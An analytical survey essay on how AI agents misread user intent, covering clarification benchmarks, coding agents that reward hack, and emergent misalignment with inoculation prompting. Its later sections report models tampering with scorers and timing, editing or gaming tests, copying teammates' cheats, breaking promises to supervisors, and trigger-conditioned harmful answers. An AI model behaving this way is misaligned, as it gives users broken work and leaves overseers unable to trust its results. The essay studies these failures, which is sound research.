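The number of questions is probably not the whole explanation. On a 50-question subset of FinInteract, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 34% to 10% when the researchers required it to ask at least one question. Since it nearly always asked one anyway, the requirement may have affected something else, such as how readily it gave a final answer. Running both benchmarks with the same instructions, step limit and reply format would help separate these explanations.

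### Is the "default" reading the natural one?

Each FinInteract question has an intended answer and a "default" answer, which Wang and colleagues define as what a non-expert would assume from the question alone. For the Meta question, their default is the segment's $62.87 billion. But someone who asks for Meta's operating income without naming a segment most likely means the whole company. An agent that assumed this and answered $46.75 billion without asking would be marked correct.

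The labels fit better in some other cases. Five annotators saw only the question and the passage and chose the answer they would record as correct. They chose the default reading 66% of the time and the intended one 34%, so the default was usually, but not always, the natural reading. Fewer than 8% reported noticing a second defensible answer.

This affects one of the paper's main claims. With search alone, GPT-4o gave the default answer to 37.0% of the questions and the intended answer to 12.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that an ordinary benchmark, which accepts one answer per question, would have overstated GPT-4o's competence by a factor of 3.1. That calculation assumes that the ordinary benchmark would always accept the default. If it accepted the default for 66% of questions and the intended answer for the rest, independently of how GPT-4o answered, its score would be

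0.66 × 37.0% + 0.34 × 12.1% = 28.5%,

which is 2.4 times the score against the intended answers. The overstatement is still large, but smaller than the paper reports.

Whether an agent should ask also depends on how many users mean the natural reading. Under the earlier rule, it should ask when the probability of another reading, times the full-information ceiling, exceeds the penalty for a question. With a ceiling of 95% and a penalty of 0.1, the agent should answer directly if 19 users in 20 mean Meta's total, because 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048. It should ask if only 66% mean the more common reading, because 0.34 × 0.95 = 0.32. FinInteract can't test this judgement because all its questions are supposed to need clarification, so an agent never loses marks for asking about a clear one.

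People did poorly on FinInteract too. Two people with financial training answered 50 of the questions after reading the passage and asking one yes-or-no question each time, and they were right 30% of the time. The limit of one question made this harder. If a question has k equally likely readings, and the person's question separates j of them from the other k − j, the chance of choosing correctly afterwards is

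(j/k)(1/j) + ((k − j)/k)(1/(k − j)) = 2/k.

The median FinInteract question has four plausible readings, so asking the user one clarifying question would allow 50% accuracy. The agents could ask several, so the human score is not an upper limit for them.

But 30% is low even with this limit. The passage contained both the default and the intended figures, so a random choice between them would have been right half the time. The annotators who couldn't ask anything chose the intended reading about as often, at 34%. The two groups answered under different conditions, so the comparison is rough, but asking one question does not seem to have helped people much. On the Chinese questions, people who could ask still gave the default answer 72% of the time. This could mean the questions are hard to clarify, the intended readings are often unnatural, or both.

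### Evidence from activations and model size

Wang and colleagues suggest that models represent the ambiguity but fail to act on it. They tested this on four open-weight Qwen models. In the two larger ones, a linear probe distinguished questions about the wrong part of a company from questions about the wrong definition of a measure, such as standard or adjusted profit. The probe was right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common type.

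This is weak evidence that the models recognise ambiguity. Every question in the probe's data was ambiguous, so the probe only had to distinguish two kinds of ambiguous question. It could have done so from wording, if some financial terms occur more often in one kind than the other. A classifier that used only the words in the question would test this.

The researchers also compared activations for each question alone with activations for the same question followed by the hidden note. The two sets separated most clearly in the last few layers of all four models. But the versions with the note are longer and contain different words, a problem that also affects the ambiguity probes on ordinary factual questions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and list the missing controls, including neutral added text, a word-based classifier, separate companies for training and testing, and steering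 to see whether the information affects behaviour.

The agents' own questions are better evidence that they notice some of the alternatives, since most of these questions mentioned the relevant type. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent that routinely asks about the period, the company and the measure together would get the same result without noticing anything particular about the question it was given.

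A comparison of Qwen3 models from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters shows that models that ask better questions do not always give better answers. The last column covers cases where the part of the company was ambiguous and the model asked a question. It gives the share of those questions that focused on the part of the company.

| Parameters | Accuracy, search only | Accuracy, search and questions | Cases in which it asked | Questions focused on the part of the company |
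|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 8.1% | 12.1% | 28% | 0% |
| 8 billion | 14.4% | 24.9% | 15% | Not reported |
| 14 billion | 18.5% | 22.5% | 36% | 0% |
| 32 billion | 27.2% | 8.4% | 61% | 68% |

The largest model asked most often, and its questions were much better focused. It was also the most accurate with search alone, but its accuracy fell by almost 19 points when it could also ask the user, which left it below the 4-billion-parameter model. In Wang and colleagues' tests, larger size improved the model's questions and its accuracy with search alone, but not its accuracy when it could both search and ask.

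Larger models were no better at spotting some kinds of ambiguity. None of the Qwen3 models, the larger commercial models or the two people asked whether revenue should include only sales recorded at a single point in time or also services recorded over a period. But only nine questions test this, and an audit found that in most of them neither answer was the total revenue a non-expert would expect. Failing to ask about such an unusual distinction is weak evidence about a model's general ability to recognise ambiguity.

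Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to write the questions and to play the user, and they removed questions that GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini could answer without the note. Removing those questions probably lowers the two models' scores, relative to other companies' models, when they don't ask the user anything. It doesn't explain why so many models fail to benefit from asking.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

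Success is easier to measure in software tasks because tests can check whether a code change works, although a change can pass the tests without doing what the user wanted. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) started with 500 real bug reports and feature requests that people had judged complete. They used GPT-4o to shorten each one, removing details such as error messages and code samples. Agents then worked in three settings: with the full report, with the short report and no chance to ask questions, and with the short report and a simulated user they could question, who had the full version.

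Without explicit instructions to ask, the agents almost never did, even when a lot of information was missing. The researchers therefore required at least some interaction in the third setting. Every model then solved significantly more tasks than it did from the short report alone, with a relative improvement of up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 recovered the most, reaching 89% of the score it got with the full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own full-report score.

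Forcing the coding agents to interact with the user helped here, as it had helped GPT-5 on InteractComp. The agents would otherwise have asked almost no questions, and the simulated user could give detailed answers. Those answers could include which files to change, so not all of the gain came from learning what the user wanted.

In a separate experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking optional and mixed full reports with shortened ones. They counted an agent as correct if it asked about a shortened report or did not ask about a full one. The table shows accuracy under three levels of encouragement. Guessing would give 50%.

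| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60% | 84% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 54% | 57% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 69% | 57% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48% | 47% | 52% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions, whatever its instructions. Llama asked too often. With moderate encouragement, it asked questions on about 95% of the full reports. Claude Sonnet 4 did best under strong encouragement, when it asked questions on about 82% of the shortened reports and only 3% of the full ones. An instruction to ask can therefore work well, but only if the model can tell when a question is needed.

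Naturally incomplete reports may be harder to recognise than the researchers' shortened ones, which contained less code and fewer error messages and links. An agent could spot many of the artificial gaps from the lack of such detail, whereas a real report may look thorough and still omit the one decision that matters.

The models also differed in when they asked questions. The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions about what they could not find there. When required to ask, Qwen 3 Coder averaged six questions, some about details it could have found itself. After the user told it which files to change, it often searched for them again. It solved 52.4% of the tasks in which it received file locations and 55.4% of the others. The tasks in which it asked for locations may have been harder, but the repeated searches are direct evidence that it made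 little use of the reply.

### Ambiguity in long searches

In a long search, an agent can encounter ambiguity several steps after the user's request. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoBench to test this, with 211 tasks that each have up to three ambiguous steps and a simulated user who can provide a clue in ordinary language. When models were given no hint that anything might be ambiguous, the best one completed 43.1% of the tasks.

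On a shared set of ambiguous steps, agents succeeded 93.4% of the time when they searched and then asked the user, 56.5% when they guessed early, and 51.9% when they searched heavily and then guessed. The agents chose their own approach, so they may have searched more when a step was harder. The clues were also designed to resolve the ambiguity. Still, the result suggests that repeated searching is a poor substitute for asking when only the user knows the answer.

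Recognising when to ask and asking well were again different skills. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task on average, but 89.5% of them led to progress. MiniMax-M2.7 asked far more often, and 60.7% of its questions led to progress. A prompt that warned agents about ambiguity raised the average score for detecting it from 45.3% to 64.9%, while the share of completed tasks rose only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

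An agent can also produce a well-sourced report on the wrong question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details from requests to three research agents, which search for sources and write long reports. They based the omissions on real requests that researchers had later made more specific. When all the important details were missing, the reports' scores against the original request fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and the benchmark. Citation accuracy did not change significantly.

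For example, one request was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsillectomy, the agent wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs. Its score for covering the original request fell from 0.83 to 0.42. The drop shows what the user loses when the agent doesn't check with them, rather than poor research, because the agent could not have known about the tonsillectomy.

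The agents were not told to ask questions. GPT-5.4 asked for clarification on 13% to 18% of the vaguest requests, and the other two models on 2% or fewer. More often, the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. Their search terms came less from the user's request and more from words that were in neither the request nor earlier results, which suggests that they filled the gaps with their own assumptions.

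Wen and colleagues published this study in October 2026, but none of the agent studies described here tested a model released since September 2026. So they can't show whether the newest agents still have these problems.

### Training agents to ask

Training can make a model ask more often and about the right thing, but this does not always make its answers more accurate. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example conversations from FinInteract, which a larger model wrote. At first, the larger model nearly always asked about the reporting period. When they told it what kind of ambiguity each question contained, about 79% of its examples asked about the right kind. They left this hint out of the training data, so the smaller model had to learn to work without it.

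On 51 new questions, the model asked the user in 100% of cases, up from 55%, and 69% of its questions to the user mentioned the right kind of ambiguity, up from 25%. Further reinforcement learning changed little. The model's accuracy in this experiment is not informative because its search tool returned the evidence for the intended answer.

In later experiments, the researchers removed this leak and trained a separate model for each of two kinds of ambiguity, testing each model on 40 questions. Training raised accuracy from 15% to 60% on questions where the definition of a measure was unclear, but lowered it from 32.5% to 22.5% on questions where it was unclear which part of the company was meant. The original model had sometimes answered this second kind correctly without asking. The trained model always asked, and it got six questions wrong that the original had answered correctly.

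Adding training examples of when not to ask made the model worse. With only seven such examples among 164, it began to answer many questions without searching, and its accuracy fell to 7.5% on questions about the part of the company and 2.5% on questions about the measure. A simpler approach was to let the original model decide whether to ask, and to use the trained model only when the original decided to. This gave 30% accuracy for the part of the company and 35% for the measure. It avoided most of the harm from unnecessary questions to the user, but lost more than half the gain on measures because the original model often failed to ask when it needed to.

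Wang and colleagues also improved GPT-5's results without training it, by instructing it to list what was unclear, ask about one item at a time, and answer only once each item was settled or the user declined to clarify. Accuracy on 50 questions rose from 34% to 46%, or six more correct answers. They didn't test these instructions separately, so the gain could come from better questions or from the rule about when to answer. The rule may well have mattered more, because GPT-5 usually asked questions without being told to but often failed to use the replies.

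## Coding agents that satisfy the tests instead of the request

A coding agent can act on the wrong concept even when the request is clear. Developers usually check software with tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected values. An agent normally has to solve the problem to make the tests pass, but it can also rewrite the tests or write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model gets a high score through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

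*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) collects examples from evaluations by METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do. One task asks for a fast program to run on a graphics processor. The scorer compares the program's output with a correct answer and times the program. OpenAI's o3 wrote a program that found the correct answer the scorer had already computed, returned it, and interfered with the timing, so the program seemed to produce the right result almost instantly.

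Unclear instructions probably don't explain this behaviour. METR had tried its tasks on people to check that the instructions were clear, and paid them more for higher scores. It knows of only one person who cheated in a comparable way, though people could cheat in other ways, such as starting the clock late.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's set of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suggests the rate was higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to bypass and may have given o3 the idea. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and the software around the agent was different.

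### What o3 answered about its own plan

When METR asked o3 whether one of its reward-hacking plans matched the user's intention, o3 answered "no" in 10 out of 10 trials. All ten trials concerned the same plan, so they show that this answer was stable but not how often o3 would recognise its other hacks. On some tasks, o3 reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted. Asking the same question about honest solutions would show how well o3 distinguishes them from hacks.

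The ten answers show that o3 could classify the plan correctly once someone had raised the user's intention, but not that it took that intention into account while making the plan. The question supplied the concept, much as labelled examples do for a probe. While working towards a high score, o3 may never have considered what the user intended, or it may have considered it and given the score more weight.

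The reasoning a model writes before it acts is closer to the decision. METR built a classifier to detect reward hacking in such reasoning, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR reviewed the 15 highest-scoring cases and confirmed that o3 had reasoned about the hack. So o3 worked out at least some of its hacks in advance, though it may not have compared them with what the user wanted.

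Other models sometimes did make that comparison. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute gave models hacking exercises with rules about which systems they could attack. In some cases, a model considered in its written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, then went ahead. If the reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision, the model was using the intended concept, but something else outweighed it.

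However, the models' reasoning often did not mention cheating. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they described their actions as wrong less than half the time, and sometimes as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect genuine misunderstanding. A model that has misread the rules does not hold the intended concept, so the same kind of forbidden action can come from any of the three failures.

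### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) identifies which concept a model applied without asking the model. It uses coding tasks changed so that the tests contradict the written request. If the request is for a function that recognises prime numbers, a changed test might require it to reject 7. No correct function can pass, so an agent that passes must have put the tests ahead of the request. Because every task separates the two concepts in this way, the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

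Each task has two versions. The *one-off* version changes the expected result of a single test. The *conflicting* version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different expected result, so the tests contradict each other as well as the request. The benchmark uses 103 difficult programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and 349 tasks from SWE-bench, where an agent must fix a problem in a real software project. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues discarded any changed test that passed with the project's own fix or with the code left as it was.

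Agents could read and edit the tests, but they were instructed not to edit them, and to stop and explain if the tests were inconsistent with the request. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, where Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% and o3 passed 49%. Cheating was much rarer on the puzzles, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The conflicting tasks give clearer evidence because two tests that require different results from the same input are harder to misread. In a large project, a single changed test can look like a deliberate design decision. For example, one task asked Claude Opus 4.1 to replace outdated setting names in a database tool, but the changed test required the outdated name to take priority. The agent followed the test and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented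 an excuse or misunderstood the task.

Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that returned different results on repeated calls and objects that counted as equal to anything.

Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, although if poor execution were the cause, we would expect more failures on harder ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that in a difficult task an agent must understand much of the project even to cheat. The measure counts only successful cheating, so GPT-4.1's total of just 13 cases on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks across two set-ups could mean that it rarely tried or that it often failed.

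### How instructions change the rate

Zhong and colleagues varied the instructions on the conflicting tasks. They also tried letting agents end a run by flagging the task for a person to review. The table shows the cheating rates for two models.

| Tasks and conditions | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, loose instructions | 92% | Over 85% |
| Puzzles, strict instructions | 1% | 33% |
| SWE-bench, strict instructions | 54% | 49% |
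| SWE-bench, with the option to flag the task | 9% | 12% |

The loosest instructions told agents to follow the description and pass all the tests, so passing was part of the request. Removing the words about passing made little difference, and both models still cheated on more than 85% of the puzzles. But the instructions still did not cover what to do if the description and the tests disagreed. A developer might have changed their mind and updated only the tests, so the request could be read as asking agents to follow the tests. The strict instructions ruled out that reading, and GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on the puzzles, so much of its cheating under the looser instructions may have come from reading the request that way by default.

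The strict instructions also ruled out that reading on SWE-bench, yet GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks. With looser instructions, its rate rose only to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's rose from 50% to 55%.

Part of the remaining cheating came from the set-up. After a failed submission, the agent received the test results and had to continue. An agent that followed its instructions by stopping and explaining the problem was therefore told that its work had failed. GPT-5 and o3 cheated far less when they could end the run by flagging the task, but this option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

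Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero but also made agents worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored that performance and stopped them from cheating by editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. These measures limit what an agent can do but may not change what it aims for.

METR added four different instructions to one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response planned a hack. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack had almost no effect. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned a hack in 14 of 20 runs, although METR thinks o3 could probably tell that the scenario was contrived.

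By contrast, the strict instructions in ImpossibleBench greatly reduced o3's cheating on the puzzles. They specified the exact problem the agent would meet and what to do about it, whereas "don't cheat" leaves the model to decide which actions count as cheating. That may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed, and nobody has compared the two kinds of instruction on the same tasks.

Other agents' work can influence a model more than a stated rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see other submissions. Of those that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected.

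The effect carried over to new problems. Among agents with no submissions to see on the new problem, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. An agent could take an accepted cheat as evidence that whoever runs the task cares only about the tests, but that doesn't explain why Vaid's agents also copied rejected cheats. They had evidence against the cheat and used it anyway, perhaps because it was a ready-made solution.

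### Cheating rates in December 2026

The newest models differ widely in how often they cheat. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on December 1, 2026, to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker scores 20 models by their average cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports further results from the same test.

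| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates are not comparable with those from ImpossibleBench, where honest success was impossible. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is also broader than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It met the target by deleting a large file that another team was still using, which defeated the purpose. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) similarly includes shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or working out an answer from information that accompanies the task.

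The confidence intervals are wide. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so a difference of a few points between the leading models may be due to chance. The gap between those models and Grok 4.7 is much too large for chance to explain.

### Capability or training?

Higher capability alone doesn't seem to cause more cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models, at 8.0% to 19.5%, cheated far less than Gemini 3.8 Flash. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. AISI found no clear relation between capability and attempted cheating in its hacking exercises, and concludes that the details of training, including alignment training, have a large effect.

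This conclusion is plausible, but comparing released models can't establish it, because they differ in capability, training and much else. An experiment that changes only the training gives more direct evidence. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to reward hack. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compared this trained model with the original and found that the trained model followed a supposed grader's preferences much more closely. Training can therefore produce a large difference between models of the same size, but this doesn't show how much of the spread in Gray Swan's results comes from training.

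A low cheating rate also doesn't show whether a model aims to do what the user wants or behaves well because it expects the test to penalise cheating. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, but a model might still recognise that it is being tested.

### Did training reward the cheating?

Reward hacking may not be an error of concept selection. If training rewarded programs for passing tests by any means, the model learned to do what was rewarded. The fault would then be in the reward, unlike in the CoinRun agent's goal misgeneralization.

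The model can often tell that the user wants a working program, but it acts to pass the tests. This looks the same to the user whatever the cause, but different causes need different fixes. A *flawed reward* rewards cheating in some training tasks, so developers have to correct the scoring. In a *wrong generalization of a sound reward*, cheating is never rewarded during training, but "pass the checks" and "solve the problem" earn the same reward, and the model learns to act on the former. The scoring is already correct in this case, so the training would instead need tasks on which the two aims lead to different actions.

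A simple calculation shows when a flawed reward favours cheating. Suppose an honest attempt earns a reward of 1 with probability p. A cheat earns 1 if the checks miss it, which happens with probability q, and otherwise costs a penalty k. Cheating has the higher expected reward when

q − (1 − q)k > p.

With a sound reward, q is zero and cheating never earns more on average than working honestly. But when Zhong and colleagues used two models as monitors on their SWE-bench tasks, the better one caught at most 65% of the cheating. If training relied on a monitor that caught 65%, q would be 0.35. Without a penalty, cheating would then earn more on average on any task that the model solves honestly less than 35% of the time. A penalty as large as the reward would make the left side 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30, so cheating would no longer earn more than honest work.

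But that penalty also makes avoiding detection more valuable. If the monitor misses a subtler kind of cheat 80% of the time, the left side is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and cheating has a higher expected reward whenever honest work succeeds less than 60% of the time. METR warns that punishing the hacks a monitor detects may teach models to hack in ways it can't detect. METR suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them.

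A task that rewards cheating is like a disambiguating example with the wrong label, because passing the tests and fulfilling the request call for different actions, and the agent is rewarded for the wrong one. A small share of correctly labelled disambiguating examples was enough to change which rule some RoBERTa models followed. A small share of exploitable tasks might likewise push a coding agent towards cheating, but the comparison is only suggestive.

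There is good evidence that some real rewards have been flawed. In a September 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic wrote that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour, and that reducing reward hacking during training gets harder as models advance. METR's results fit this explanation. Its evaluations give a model no reward, so METR treats cheating in them as a habit carried over from similar training tasks.

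### Evidence that would separate the two causes

A flawed reward and wrong generalisation from a sound reward can produce the same cheating, so the model's behaviour after training isn't enough to tell which one caused it. The most direct evidence would be the training record, which usually only the developer can see. If cheats often earned high rewards, the reward was flawed, but if the record contains none that did and the model still cheats, it generalised wrongly. To check this, the developer has to recognise the cheats, which is difficult because a successful one may look like good work.

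A stronger test would be to retrain the same starting model with the known loopholes closed and everything else unchanged. If the cheating disappeared, the loopholes caused it. If it persisted, either some loopholes remained or the model had learned from correctly scored tasks to aim for passing checks.

The two causes can also occur together. A model might earn rewards in training for skipping difficult tests and later read a hidden answer file. The flawed reward explains why it began to cheat, but the model has also generalized beyond the behaviour that earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can reward hack from a narrow habit, such as always marking hard tests to be skipped, without considering what its grader rewards. Another model may represent the grader and adapt to whatever the grader seems to reward, which they call *reward-seeking*.

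In one example, a model still in training received a request for a random odd number. Stray text next to the request described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered "4".

Højmark and colleagues developed a way to measure this tendency by changing what a model believes. They fine-tune one copy of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, in which the grader prefers a feature f and another authority, such as the developer, prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. For code, f might be one of two equivalent ways to write a loop. The measure is

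grader gap = rate of f in the first copy − rate of f in the second copy.

If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both the grader and the developer would have a gap near zero, and one that follows the developer would have a negative gap. Because the grader's and developer's preferences are opposed, a model can't satisfy both, so a general tendency to please would not by itself produce a positive gap.

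They applied the method to several stages of a reinforcement learning run for o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training continued, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero. In the model that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack, the gap for one feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original gpt-oss-120b. So a model can favour the grader somewhat even if nobody deliberately trained it to reward hack.

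The method changes the model's beliefs and shows that its beliefs about the grader influence what it does. This is stronger evidence than o3's answers about its plan. But the grader gap doesn't show whether the original reward was flawed. A model trained with a perfect grader, whose judgements always match the developer's wishes, could also learn to seek the grader's approval and then behave differently where nobody is grading.

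The same dependence appeared in tests of honesty. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Late in the o3 run, whether the model kept its promise depended heavily on whether the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task. Early in the run, the documents had made little difference.

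## Chat models that learn a narrower or broader trait than the examples were meant to teach

Developers also shape chat models by fine-tuning them on example conversations, but the examples rarely make clear which of their traits the model should adopt. A correct answer to a maths question, written in Spanish, shows both good arithmetic and a choice of language, and the developer may care about only one. The model may then learn a broader trait than the developer intended, such as writing in Spanish on every subject, or a narrower one, such as being careful only with maths.

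Fine-tuning models on insecure code taught them a broader trait than intended, and they gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Placing a sentence of instruction before the examples made the trait narrower. Training Claude to resist temptation in scenes that resembled a test taught it too narrow a trait, and its behaviour elsewhere improved little. Examples that explained the reasons for good behaviour, in situations unlike the test, made that trait broader.

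### Capital letters and Spanish

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, took short maths questions and rewrote the answers in Spanish and capital letters, keeping them correct. After fine-tuning on these answers, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used both Spanish and capitals when answering general questions from another dataset. The training data had not shown whether either trait was meant only for maths answers.

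The researchers then repeated the training with a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the user's message. Every example now began with "You always speak in Spanish", while the questions and answers stayed the same. When they tested the model without this sentence, it almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When they trained with a sentence about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish but almost never in capitals. Tan and colleagues call the method *inoculation prompting* because it deliberately brings out a trait during training to suppress it later.

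The method also worked when the two traits never occurred together. In a second experiment, half the training answers were in Spanish and half in French. Without any added sentence, the model answered new questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. Adding the sentence about Spanish before the Spanish answers made the model reliably answer in French. Inoculating the French answers instead made it reliably answer in Spanish.

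Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its learning of capitals, for reasons the researchers could not identify. This did not happen in Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model.

### Why one sentence changes the lesson

Tan and colleagues suggest that the added sentence makes the trait less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model. The logistic loss from the earlier two-weight example shows how this could work. If the model already gives Spanish a probability p, the push towards Spanish from one training example is proportional to

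1 − p.

Suppose the model would normally answer in Spanish 1% of the time. The push towards Spanish is then 0.99. If the instruction raises that probability to 95%, the push falls to 0.05, about a twentieth as much. Capitals are as unlikely as before, so the push towards them stays the same.

Measurements during training fit this account. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained with Spanish inoculated, English answers in capitals quickly became highly probable under a neutral prompt, but the probability of Spanish answers without capitals soon stopped rising.

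Another experiment tested whether the inoculation sentence works through what the model associates with it. The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in capitals when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then used these two sentences for inoculation. The Bob sentence worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, although it does not mention the language. The Alice sentence worked less well. Spanish answers without capitals should have become highly probable, but their average log-probability levelled off at about −5, a probability of about 0.7%. A learned association can therefore replace an explicit instruction, but not reliably.

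Inoculation doesn't erase a trait. Tan and colleagues found that prompts, including some not used in training, could still bring out inoculated traits fairly easily. They think the model may learn to express the trait only when something in the prompt triggers it.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views in conversations unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*. Qureshi, introducing an interview with Owain Evans, one of the researchers, writes that after small changes like this to their training data, models suggested stealing cargo from ships, invited Hitler's cabinet to a historical dinner party, and wrote a story about travelling back in time to kill the infant Einstein.

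The training examples only required the model to write insecure code. Both "write insecure code" and "behave harmfully" fit those examples, but the second also applies to subjects unrelated to code, such as ship cargo and dinner parties. The model applied this second concept, which is broader than anything the examples showed.

Tan and colleagues reproduced the effect and found that the examples need not be harmful. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers that expressed unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also produced some broadly harmful answers, while training on popular tastes did not. The examples contained no harmful behaviour for the model to extend. Tan and colleagues propose that the model treats the data as a sign of ill intent and moves away from its usual character as a helpful assistant. Insecure code is a more plausible sign of ill intent than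 a taste for recorder music, but a shift away from the usual character would explain both results, whatever prompts it.

The researchers then placed the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples. This substantially reduced the broad misbehaviour caused by training on insecure code, odd tastes and reward hacking. The models still showed the narrow behaviour they had been trained on, even when prompted without the sentence. So a model can learn to write insecure code and remain mostly harmless elsewhere.

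The sentence worked only if it described the trait. In the insecure-code experiment, a prompt that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded placebo that mentioned only writing code did not. Small differences in wording also mattered, since prompts that mentioned malice worked better than ones that mentioned only evil.

A further experiment made the harmful trait conditional on a trigger phrase. The training data combined 6,000 examples of insecure code, where the request contained the phrase, with 6,000 examples of secure code, where it did not. The resulting model gave harmful answers when the phrase was present and acceptable ones when it was absent, so it could still behave well. Calling the assistant evil did little to inoculate this model. Adding the condition, by saying that the assistant was evil only when the request contained an unusual token, worked even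 though the sentence did not identify the token.

This may explain an earlier result of Betley and colleagues, in which training on insecure code caused less broad misbehaviour if the conversation gave an educational reason for the code. That reason would then have acted as an inoculation, because it explained the code without ill intent.

### Why training favours the broad trait

The broad trait does not depend on one model or training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, who found it across model families and sizes, even when they trained only a single *rank-1 adapter*. Such an adapter leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to one layer. If x is the layer's input, the correction to its output is

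b(a · x),

where a and b are lists of numbers that training chooses. The adapter can therefore only add more or less of one fixed direction, b, much as a researcher does when steering a model. If a · x is similar for coding questions and dinner-party questions, the adapter changes both. To change only the answers about code, training has to find an a that responds to code and ignores everything else.

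A model with two weights shows why training may settle on a fairly broad solution even when a narrow one is available. Let d be 1 for coding requests and 0 for all others, and let the score for a harmful answer be

s = −5 + w₀ + w₁d.

Raising the weight w₀ makes harmful answers more likely on every request, while raising w₁ does so only on coding requests. With both at zero, the probability of a harmful answer is 1/(1 + e⁵), or 0.7%. Training on insecure code alone raises both weights equally, because d is always 1. When each reaches 3, the score is +1 on coding requests and −2 on others, which gives probabilities of 73% and 12%. Setting w₀ to 0 and w₁ to 6 would fit the code equally well and leave other answers unchanged. But the sum of the squared weights would be 36 instead of 18, so the narrow solution requires a larger change to the model.

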